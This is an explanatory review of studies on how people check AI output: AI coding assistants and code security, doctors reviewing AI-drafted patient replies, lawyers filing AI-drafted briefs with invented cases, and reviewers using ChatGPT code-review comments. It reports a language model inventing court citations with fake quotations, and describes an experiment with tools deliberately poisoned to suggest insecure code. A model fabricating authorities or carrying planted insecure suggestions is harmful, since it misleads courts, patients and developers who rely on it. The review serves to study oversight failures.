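Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people up to two hours to write several short pieces of code. Most were students, and about one in seven was a professional. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. The assistant sat in a side panel, where people typed a request and could copy the answer into their program. Everyone could search the web and knew the tasks were about security. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

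| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

A flaw was easy to miss in the folder task, where the program had to open a file only if it was inside "/safedir". One participant asked the assistant for this and received code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". This looks like a direct translation of the instruction, but the path "/safedir/../private" also begins that way, and the two dots lead back out of the folder. To see the flaw, the participant had to imagine such a path, much as the programmer at the online shop has to imagine an order dated 31 March.

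Testing did not necessarily help. Another participant received message-signing code that would not run. The participant worked out from the error messages which library was missing, wrote tests, and, once the code passed them, submitted a solution that was correct but insecure.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The group without an assistant had only 14 people, so each one counts for about seven percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for training and experience, chance alone would have produced an overall difference that large about one time in 18, just short of the usual standard of one in 20. No single task met the stricter standard they set because they were testing several.

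The paper's figures for the database task also conflict. According to the text, 36 per cent of people with the assistant and 7 per cent of people without it left the database open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters commands through an ordinary form field. The paper's table implies that the second figure was 21 per cent, or three people instead of one. The difference between the groups is just statistically significant if one person without the assistant made the error, but it could easily be chance if three did.

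On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Within the assistant group, those who trusted it more did worse. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers.

### Who wrote secure code with the assistant

Perry and colleagues compared each submission with the assistant's closest answer and found that 87 per cent of the secure submissions had needed significant edits. Insecure submissions ranged from direct copies to heavily changed code.

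Secure answers were also more common when people put more effort into the request, such as by supplying the opening line of a function or asking for a small helper function instead of the whole solution. Some people changed the "temperature", a setting that makes the model's answers more or less varied. On the encryption task, 20 per cent of those who changed it gave insecure answers, compared with 70 per cent of those who left it alone. People often used the assistant's last answer as their next request, but this was much less common among requests that led to secure code. People mentioned security in only 1 per cent of all requests.

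These comparisons don't show that editing or rephrasing makes code secure. Participants chose whether to edit, and those who did may have known more. On the encryption and database tasks, people with security experience directly copied the assistant's answers less than half as often as people without it. Also, if the assistant rarely gave a secure answer, almost any secure submission had to differ from what it offered.

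### A shopping list in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) set a longer task. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions in the language C for a shopping list, such as ones to add an item, swap two items or save the list to a file. The program stored the items as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers manage memory by hand, and a small mistake can let an attacker take over the program. Of the 105 people who signed up, 58 submitted code, 29 with assistance and 29 without. The assisted group received inline completions whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second.

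Three of the researchers spent a combined 66 hours reading every submission together, without knowing which group each came from. They counted a bug as severe if it was one of the 25 most dangerous types listed by MITRE, an American non-profit.

For functions that passed the basic tests, the assisted group averaged 22 per cent fewer severe bugs per line than the unassisted group, but Sandoval and colleagues did not claim that the assistant made code safer. They used a method from drug trials for testing whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit, and set the limit at 10 per cent more severe bugs per line. The assisted group stayed within the limit for functions that compiled, but the result for functions that passed the tests narrowly missed statistical significance. Readers can easily mistake the limit for a measured increase of 10 per cent.

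Other ways of counting make the assistant look slightly worse. The assisted students averaged 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, and the others averaged 2.09. In total, the assisted group's compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs and the other group's contained 290, mainly because the assisted students produced 204 such functions and the others only 139. Comparing totals favors the group that finished fewer functions, because unfinished functions add no bugs even though they are of little use.

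The researchers also used a log of accepted suggestions to trace the origin of 564 bugs in the assisted group's code. Students had written 63 per cent of the bugs, and 36 per cent came from Codex. Students had modified more than half of the buggy suggestions without removing the bug. Codex had supplied 34 per cent of the lines of code, so a line from Codex was about as likely to contain a bug as a line from a student.

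One bug, examined more closely, was in a function that was supposed to copy an item's name but saved only its memory address. The name could then be lost if another part of the program cleared that memory. The bug remained in the final programs of 24 assisted students, and for 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion. When a student wrote the bug first, Codex usually later suggested it too.

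These 24 students accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained the bug, or 23 per cent. Developers in the eye-tracking study by Alakmeh and colleagues used a similar share of the suggestions they looked at, so the many rejections are poor evidence that the students had spotted the bug.

### Why the results differ

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their only C task, and they point out that Sandoval and colleagues' experiment used only C.

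The kind of mistake probably matters more than the language. A C program needs checks almost everywhere it uses a memory address, and students kept forgetting them with or without Codex. In the encryption and signing tasks, security depended largely on one choice, such as which library to use. Someone without an assistant had to look this up and might come across a warning. The assistant's code often used libraries whose own documentation says they are insecure, and people who copied the code had less reason to open that documentation. An assistant can therefore make code less secure by replacing a search, even if people read its suggestions as carefully as their own code.

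The form of the suggestions also differed. People using the side panel could ask for a whole function and paste it in, while the C students received short pieces as they typed and had two weeks to revise them. The experiments also measured security differently, and a long program with one flaw scores well on bugs per line but fails when the whole answer is graded as secure or insecure.

Because the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much each difference contributed. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a further experiment, by Asare and colleagues, in which 25 students and professionals did two C tasks. Code written with Copilot was more secure on the harder problem, but there was no difference on the easier one. This hints that Copilot's effect depends on how well people would have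 done alone.

### Results with newer assistants

Later experiments have mostly found small differences, some favouring the AI. Jost and colleagues asked 159 developers to write part of a web application in Python with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or Gemini Advanced, the paid version launched in 2024. They scored each working program from 0 to 5 for avoiding five kinds of vulnerability, and the averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. The differences were not statistically significant, though the gap between no AI and the paid version came close. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code.

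The gains were limited to certain kinds of bug. Without AI, 40 per cent of the programs stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19 per cent with Gemini. SQL injection fell from 21 per cent to about 10. Gemini made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, in which another website tricks a user's browser into sending a command. About 95 per cent of programs in every group were open to it. In the earlier experiment, SQL injection was at least as common with Codex as without it, and apparently more common. The tasks and participants were different, but better models are a likely reason for the change.

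Professionals did no better on a harder test. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with Copilot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to get a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. On the Gmail task, Copilot raised the share of working programs from 45 to 91 per cent and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23.

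No program was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, no developer checked that the server's security certificate belonged to the server the program meant to contact. Because every program fell short, counting the fully secure ones can't show whether Copilot made security worse. Individual flaws were about as common in both groups. On the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot allowed outdated encryption, as did 19 of the 22 without it. Developers admitted that their code was insecure after three of the 44 tasks with Copilot and eight of the 44 without. The difference fits the overconfidence found in 2022, but it could be due to chance.

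The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chats and added one request to improve the code according to security best practices. Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42 per cent of the missing certificate checks, but left several flaws in the Gmail code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed sessions with 15 professional engineers, also describes assistants leaving security incomplete unless someone asks for it.

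If people often accept hidden flaws, those flaws might also cause problems for the next developer to work on the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all professionals. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without the AI assistants of late 2024. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. Whether the first developer had used AI made no significant difference to the second developer's speed or code quality. This is fairly reassuring, but the researchers did not count the mistakes that had slipped through. The experiment also came before coding agents were common, and neither Gemini nor Copilot worked as an agent in the two security experiments.

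### Tool errors and missed errors

All these comparisons share a problem. The number of bugs left in suggested code depends on both the tool and the person checking it:

r = e × m

Here e is the number of mistakes the tool makes per 100 lines, m is the share of them that the user misses, and r is the number that remain. We can measure only r from a finished program, but the concern about skimming is that it raises m.

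The C experiment shows how little we can learn from r. Sandoval and colleagues found about 15 bugs per 100 lines, with similar rates for the students' lines and the model's. Perhaps the students and the model each made 30 mistakes per 100 lines, and the students caught half of each. Or perhaps the students made 30 and caught half of them, while the model made only 18 and the students caught a sixth of those. The second case is the one people worry about, but both would leave the same number of bugs in the finished programs.

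Researchers can measure e by testing code that the model wrote without a person. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies. Sandoval and colleagues also had Codex write the shopping list alone and examined five of the resulting programs. These had 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly fewer than the 2.21 in the assisted students' code. The students' checking may have removed almost no severe bugs, but five programs are too few to tell. Among functions that passed the basic tests, Codex alone did slightly worse than the assisted students.

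A better tool also changes m. In a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers described by Gao and colleagues, respondents found syntax errors in AI code easiest to fix, and misunderstandings and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose. If a new model makes fewer mistakes but most of them are hard to diagnose, e falls while m rises, and people might miss a larger share of the mistakes even though fewer bugs remain.

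To measure m, experimenters have to control which mistakes the tool suggests. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts. The researchers rigged two tools to suggest insecure code, as if an attacker had tampered with the training data. One group used a tool that wrote code from a description, another used a tool that completed code as they typed, and a third had no tool.

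Developers using the tool that wrote code from a description accepted the insecure code 70 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Between 70 and 100 per cent of their programs were vulnerable, compared with 30 to 80 per cent among those using the completion tool. The experiment gives much stronger evidence than any count of bugs in ordinary use that people accept a tool's mistakes, but it didn't measure how often a normal assistant makes them.

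Even so, a high m doesn't prove that people skimmed. They may have read the code closely without knowing that it was insecure, as probably happened with the certificate check that all 44 Java developers left out. To tell the two apart, researchers could later show each participant similar code and ask what is wrong with it. Someone who finds the flaw then, but accepted it earlier, knew enough to catch it the first time.

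To find out whether the tool causes people to miss errors, researchers would also need to give other people the same faulty code from another source, such as a colleague or a web page. If both groups miss the error equally often, the problem is with reading other people's code in general. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, similarly held the code constant when they had 173 programmers attempt a problem alone and then gave them an AI solution with or without explanatory comments. Programmers used more of the solution when it had comments, whatever their level of expertise. Repeating the experiment with an error planted in the solution could show whether comments help people find the mistake or just make them more willing to accept it.

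## AI drafts sent under a professional's name: doctors' messages and court filings

Many American hospitals and clinics now offer their doctors AI drafts of replies to messages that patients send through a portal, a secure website connected to the patient's medical record. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, put the rise in messages during the COVID-19 pandemic at 157 per cent, and the volume has stayed high since. A doctor can send the draft as it stands, edit it or write a reply from scratch, and the patient receives the reply under the doctor's name in every case.

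### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in such drafts, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington handled 18 simulated messages, each with an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

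- a typing error in the name of a drug
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child as a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

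These ranges also mean that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edited reply therefore does not prove that the doctor checked the medical advice.

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 80 per cent that they reduced mental effort and 75 per cent that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention overwork and a tendency to accept an answer that matches one's first guess, and the number of missed errors fits all three explanations.

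PcMed Project describes all 20 doctors as working from drafts and mentions no group that answered the same messages unaided. Without that comparison, which Skitka's simulated flights had, the experiment can't show that the drafts made doctors less attentive. Doctors in an unaided group would probably have avoided some errors more often than others. A doctor writing her own reply would be unlikely to reproduce someone else's typing error in a drug name, but she might well give out-of-date vaccine advice from memory or mistake the child's illness for a virus.

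### The child with a "stomach bug"

The child in the simulated message had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which the body lacks insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, and acids build up in the blood. Common signs are thirst, frequent urination, vomiting and stomach pain, and the condition can kill a child who doesn't get hospital treatment. Medical Economics reports that the message described textbook signs, that the draft offered generic advice about stomach viruses, and that only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem.

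The usual advice for a stomach virus is rest and small sips of fluid. A doctor who checks a reply giving this advice sentence by sentence may find nothing false, since each sentence is good advice for a child with a virus. The fault is that the reply doesn't tell the parent to take the child to hospital now. To notice this, the doctor has to return to the parent's message, consider all the signs together and think of an illness the draft doesn't mention.

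A missing warning is harder to catch than a false statement, which the doctor can compare with what she knows. Any reply leaves out thousands of things, nearly all of them irrelevant, so she notices an important omission only if she already has her own idea of what the reply should contain. When she writes from scratch, she forms that idea first, because she has to decide what may be wrong with the patient before she can write anything. She can skip that step if she starts from a draft, and a plausible diagnosis on the screen may also keep her from thinking of others.

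*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also notes that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. It reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. But speech recognition tends to produce wrong words, which a reviewer can see on the page, rather than omissions.

Biro's results give this argument little support. Fifteen doctors missed the child's illness, but at least 13 also left the misspelt drug name uncorrected, and a difference of two doctors could easily be chance. Perhaps the doctors weren't reading closely enough to see even a visible mistake, or some saw the misspelling and thought it harmless.

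### Answers where a doctor would ask

If omissions are hard to notice, it matters how often AI drafts contain them. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies by clinicians at an American hospital system. The clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, while models given only minimal instructions did so in 2 per cent of their drafts. The models' drafts were much more likely to explain what was wrong (89 per cent, against 34 per cent of clinicians' replies) and to recommend treatment (82 per cent against 19).

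Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) retells the example of a 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medicine who wrote that she had persistent nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. The dietary advice may have been sensible, and a doctor skimming the draft for mistakes could have approved it.

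Better instructions closed much of the gap. When the instructions described the eight themes that clinicians' replies tend to cover, such as symptom questions and backup plans, the share of drafts with a symptom question rose from 2 to 26 per cent.

Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing the drafts would save. A second model, which they had trained as a judge, compared each draft with the reply a clinician had written to the same message and counted what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. From these counts they calculated the share of the draft she would keep and the share of her own reply that the draft already contained. The estimated saving is the harmonic mean of the two shares, an average that stays low unless both are high.

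| Starting point | Share of it the clinician would keep | Share of her reply already there | Estimated saving in edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, told about the themes | 20% | 43% | 26% |
| Reply by another clinician | 26% | 25% | 24% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the commercial models tested, and its draft would have saved about as much editing as a colleague's reply. The low figures therefore reflect differences in how clinicians write as much as the quality of the drafts. The AI draft contained more of what the clinician wanted, but she would have had to read and delete four fifths of it.

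Dartmouth College, where the researchers work, drew a stronger conclusion. Its press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), reports that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would spend writing the reply themselves. That may be true, but the researchers did not time anyone. The release also mentions 146,000 conversations, but about 144,000 of those were used to train models. The figures in the table come from 100 partly synthetic messages, and the comparison between clinicians comes from only 40 of those.

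The estimate also assumes that clinicians edit each draft until it says what they would have written themselves, which the doctors in Biro's study did not do. A doctor who approves the dietary advice unchanged spends no time editing, so a hospital that measured only her time would count the draft as a success.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

At work, clinicians ignore most drafts. Hu and colleagues' review covers several pilots in which hospitals added drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4 to clinicians' real inboxes. Clinicians used 12 per cent of the drafts in one pilot, 17.5 per cent in another and 20 per cent in a third. In the second, they used only 2.6 per cent with little or no editing. If that is a share of all the drafts, it is about one in seven of those they used. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, likewise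 found low adoption in real-world pilots and a near-universal need for edits before sending.

This differs greatly from Biro's simulation, where more than a third of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. A doctor with a real inbox often knows the patient and will have to deal with the consequences of a bad reply. She can also ignore drafts for difficult questions, so the ones she uses are probably safer than average. Biro's figures therefore don't measure how often real patients receive mistakes.

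*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a different result from a hospital outside the English-speaking world, where clinicians started from the draft in 58 per cent of cases. Doctors who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86 per cent of its words, so clinicians may change little of a draft when they adopt it. They wrote these replies faster, but the extra time they spent reading beforehand cancelled out the gain.

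The extra reading time is some of the best evidence that clinicians examine drafts. In another pilot in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying. In examples from that pilot, they kept the pleasantries and changed the substance. However, a doctor with a draft has more text to read, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean she read more closely. These pilots measured use, editing and time, but not how many mistakes reached patients.

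When clinicians ignore AI drafts, fewer dangerous ones reach patients. In a simulated study of messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues also review, about 7 per cent of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 70 dangerous ones. Suppose clinicians missed the danger in two thirds of those they used, as the doctors in Biro's study did. About 47 dangerous replies would reach patients if clinicians used every draft, and about nine if they used a random fifth of them. These totals are only illustrative, because the inputs come from different studies and an old model. As drafts improve and clinicians use more of them, this protection shrinks, and safety depends more on how much the drafts have improved and how carefully people check them.

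Clinicians may have good reasons to like drafts that save no time. In the pilot with 20 per cent use, reading and writing times did not change, but clinicians' scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. Not having to start a reply from scratch at the end of a long day is a real benefit. But clinicians could also feel relieved because they no longer have to think through what the patient needs, and their employer can't distinguish the two explanations using a workload questionnaire.

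### The brief that persuaded a judge

Lawyers also sign text that an AI has drafted. Under American federal rules, a lawyer's signature on a court filing certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law supports the argument. But language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with realistic names, dates and page numbers.

The Central District of California's sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025) describes one such case step by step. Jackie Lacey was suing her insurer, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents the insurer could keep confidential. The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. He asked both sides for a short brief on one question.

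One of Lacey's lawyers used several AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm. They used it to write the brief without knowing that it came from AI, and they didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

One invention was the case *Booth v. Allstate*, which the brief quoted as holding that "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." The brief also attributed a long passage to a real 1985 decision that does not contain it. Both quotations strongly supported Lacey's position. Wilner wrote that he was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities and discovered the problem only when he looked them up to learn more. He added that the inventions had nearly ended up in a judicial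 order.

That afternoon, Wilner emailed the lawyers that he could not find the two references. About two hours later, they sent a new version that omitted them but still had about half a dozen other AI errors. They had corrected only what he pointed out, much as the Pittsburgh students missed errors that Word had not underlined. In their email, the lawyers called the two references an accident and did not mention AI.

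Wilner threw out the briefs, refused Lacey's side the documents it wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He took little comfort that the invented authorities were fairly close to the actual law, but that similarity helps explain why he believed them at first. The quotations were roughly what a real case could have contained, whereas a brief that got the law badly wrong might have made an experienced judge suspicious.

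### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain invented material. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

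The number of cases rose steeply before it began to fall. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating." But Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

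Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence about whether lawyers check more carefully, because a tool that invents fewer cases leaves fewer for them to miss. Recent quarters may also look low because some decisions reach the database late.

Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. His database doesn't show how common the problem is, because it includes only fabrications that someone caught and a court then wrote about. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, or how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and checked properly. The rise before 2026 could reflect more use of AI and more suspicious judges as well as more carelessness.

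### Errors that careful reading cannot find

Lacey's lawyers may have read their brief closely, but that would not have told them whether *Booth v. Allstate* exists. A careful reader can notice that an argument contradicts itself or conflicts with something they already know, but a lawyer has to check court records to find out whether a case is real.

Much the same is true of some of the doctors' drafts. Hicks gives a table of what catches each kind of legal mistake, and it extends naturally to medicine:

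| Error in the draft | Can the draft alone reveal it? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt drug name | Yes, to a reader who knows the drug | Close reading |
| Out-of-date vaccine advice | Only if the reader knows the current advice | Looking up the current advice |
| Missing warning about the child's illness | No | Rereading the parent's message and considering other causes |
| Invented case | No | Searching for the citation |
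| Real case that doesn't support the point | Rarely | Reading the case |
| Real case that a later court overturned | Only if the reader knows | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did to a decision |
| Argument that gives away too much | Yes, to a lawyer who knows the client | Knowledge of the case |

Code has both kinds of error. A programmer can catch the faulty date filter by comparing it with the comment above it, but has to open an encryption library's documentation to find out that the library is insecure.

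Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and exposes nearly every invented case. At two minutes each, Lacey's lawyers could have looked up all 27 citations in under an hour.

The invented citations show that lawyers skipped an outside check. They are weak evidence that people skim AI text, which is a different failure and needs a different remedy. In ordinary legal research, a lawyer has to find a case before citing it, so the check happens as part of the writing. An AI draft supplies the citation without the search, as the coding assistant did with libraries in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

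Lookups are also easy to automate. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a free tool that finds the case behind a citation, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. But these tools show only that a case exists. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases in such a brief may all be real, and a lawyer who doesn't open them because every citation passed the lookup makes an omission error.

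## Code review that starts from an AI's comments

When an AI tool has already commented on a pull request, the reviewer may be tempted to assume that the lines without comments are fine, much as a lawyer may trust citations that have all passed the lookup. Such comments are now common. In a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, 93 per cent had seen a bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

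The most direct experiment on how an AI's comments affect code reviewers dates from 2024 and used GPT-4. Its figures for the AI's performance are out of date, since current tools are much better at finding bugs. How reviewers responded to the comments is still of interest, partly because there is little newer evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a benchmark of review agents, still cited the experiment as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much.

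### Forty-eight planted issues

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review small programs such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. The six programs, each written in both Java and Python, ran from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. Most were flaws that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match the code's behavior, and about a quarter to a third were bugs. The researchers avoided bugs that crash the program because an author would normally catch those before requesting a review.

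Developers reviewed the programs under three conditions:

- with no AI review
- with a review by ChatGPT, whose comments they could keep, edit, delete or add to
- with a complete review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told developers that it was automatically generated.

The complete review imitated a far better tool than any that existed at the time. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

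| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review they received (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues they kept from it (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in their final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in their final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
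| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89 per cent of the issues ChatGPT raised. The totals in the table give 81 per cent, presumably because the higher figure is the average of each developer's share. Their final reviews were longer than those of developers without AI, but contained no more of the planted issues. ChatGPT's reviews already included 42 per cent of the planted issues on average, so the developers seem to have added very few.

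The additional issues were mostly minor. Two experienced developers who had not taken part rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. Planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found without AI averaged 1.8, and other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. In one of the lowest-rated comments, ChatGPT called a method interesting and its logic sound, then suggested explaining the conditions. The two raters agreed only loosely, though they seldom gave the same issue opposite scores.

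ChatGPT also missed some severe bugs. One program converts decimal numbers into other formats, including hexadecimal (base 16). The researchers changed the hexadecimal conversion to use base 8, so entering 255 would give 377 instead of FF. The faulty line runs without an error and looks normal, especially since the program also converts to base 8. It gives the right answer for numbers from 0 to 7. A reviewer has to compare the 8 with the name of the format to catch the bug, and a reviewer who goes from one AI comment to the next has no reason to check that line.

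Developers took longer on average with the AI reviews, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Even the complete review showed no sign of saving time, since people still had to read each comment, find the code it referred to and decide whether it was right. Neither kind of AI review made people significantly more confident, unlike the assistant in Perry and colleagues' security experiment.

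Keeping 89 per cent of the comments does not show that reviewers were careless, because most of the comments may have been fair. Tufano and colleagues planted mistakes in the code but none in the AI's comments, so they could not measure how often reviewers accept a wrong one. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes a test of this with 385 participants, who had to accept or reject a proposed correction to the code under review. They accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex. Whether the correction was labelled as coming from a human or an AI made no statistically supported difference.

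### How much less did reviewers search?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that AI comments draw reviewers to the lines they mark, at the expense of the rest of the program. A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If reviewers keep everything useful in the AI review, the share of issues in the final review is

f = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the share already in the AI review and h is the share of the remaining issues that the reviewer finds. With a at 42 per cent and f at 50, h comes to only about 14 per cent. Developers without AI found 50 per cent of all the planted issues. If they would also have found 50 per cent of those that ChatGPT missed, a developer who searched just as hard with ChatGPT's review would have ended up with 71 per cent.

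But perhaps they would not have. If ChatGPT mainly caught the easy issues, the rest were hard, and developers without AI may have missed nearly all of them too. At the extreme, h would be 14 per cent for everyone, and the comments would have done no harm. To settle this, one could take only the issues ChatGPT missed, such as the base-8 bug, and compare how often people found them with and without its review. The main results combine all the planted issues, but the data are public, so someone could still make this comparison.

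Other research suggests that people and AI reviewers tend to notice different things, which makes it more likely that people really do search less when they start from an AI's comments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 pull requests with earlier human reviews. ChatGPT raised only 10 per cent of the points the humans had made, and about 40 per cent of its other points were meaningful. However, comments on real projects often reflect local habits or taste, so the overlap may be greater for planted issues.

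The count of distinct lines is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI as without. The total fell from 484 to 371 because developers who reviewed the same program commented on more of the same lines. Some of that overlap was inevitable, since they all received the same AI review and kept most of it. The complete review had fewer comments to copy, and its total was between the other two, as one would expect if copying were the main cause of the drop.

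Two colleagues who review the same change independently will often catch different mistakes, so the second review is worth having. If both start from the same AI comments and keep most of them, their reviews automatically overlap, and the second adds less.

A reviewer may also leave a line without a comment because they read it and thought it was fine. Tufano and colleagues logged what developers did in the code editor but did not track their eyes, so we can't tell who never looked at a faulty line and who looked without seeing the fault. Developers given ChatGPT's review kept searching for issues themselves. They added an average of 4.7 to the ones they kept from it, compared with 7.7 in reviews written from scratch, and some of the difference is presumably issues that ChatGPT had already listed.

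The main result is also imprecise, because there were only 24 reviews per condition. According to the fitted model, ChatGPT's review could have anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. Someone who finds 50 per cent of the issues without help might find anywhere from about 33 to 66 per cent with it. The result rules out a huge benefit from GPT-4's reviews, but the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

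The developers had no time to get used to the tool, either. After a few months with a review bot, a developer might learn that it is poor at spotting logic errors and look for those herself, or she might stop looking for errors because the bot is usually right. The developers also reviewed whole programs they had never seen, whereas a colleague usually reviews a change to code she partly knows.

If reviewers do search less, a better tool would reduce the harm. Suppose a tool finds 90 per cent of the issues. A reviewer who finds half of the rest misses five of every 100 issues, and one who finds only 14 per cent of the rest misses about nine. Both do far better than the unaided developers in the experiment, who missed half. The concern would then be the kind of issues that remain, because the tool cannot detect them and nobody else may be looking for them.

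### When a comment works as a reminder

An earlier experiment with human comments partly contradicts the idea that comments narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) gave each of 85 developers one of two Java changes, each containing three bugs, two of them of the same kind. About half of the developers saw a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of this pair. The researchers expected these developers to find the other bug of that kind more often and the third bug less often.

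In the first change, the comment was about a crash that happens when a function receives a missing value. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume other code has already checked for missing values. In the second change, the comment was about an ordinary edge case, much like the last day in the date function.

| Developers who found the bug | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
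| First change: the other missing-value bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change: the different bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change: the other edge-case bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change: the different bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

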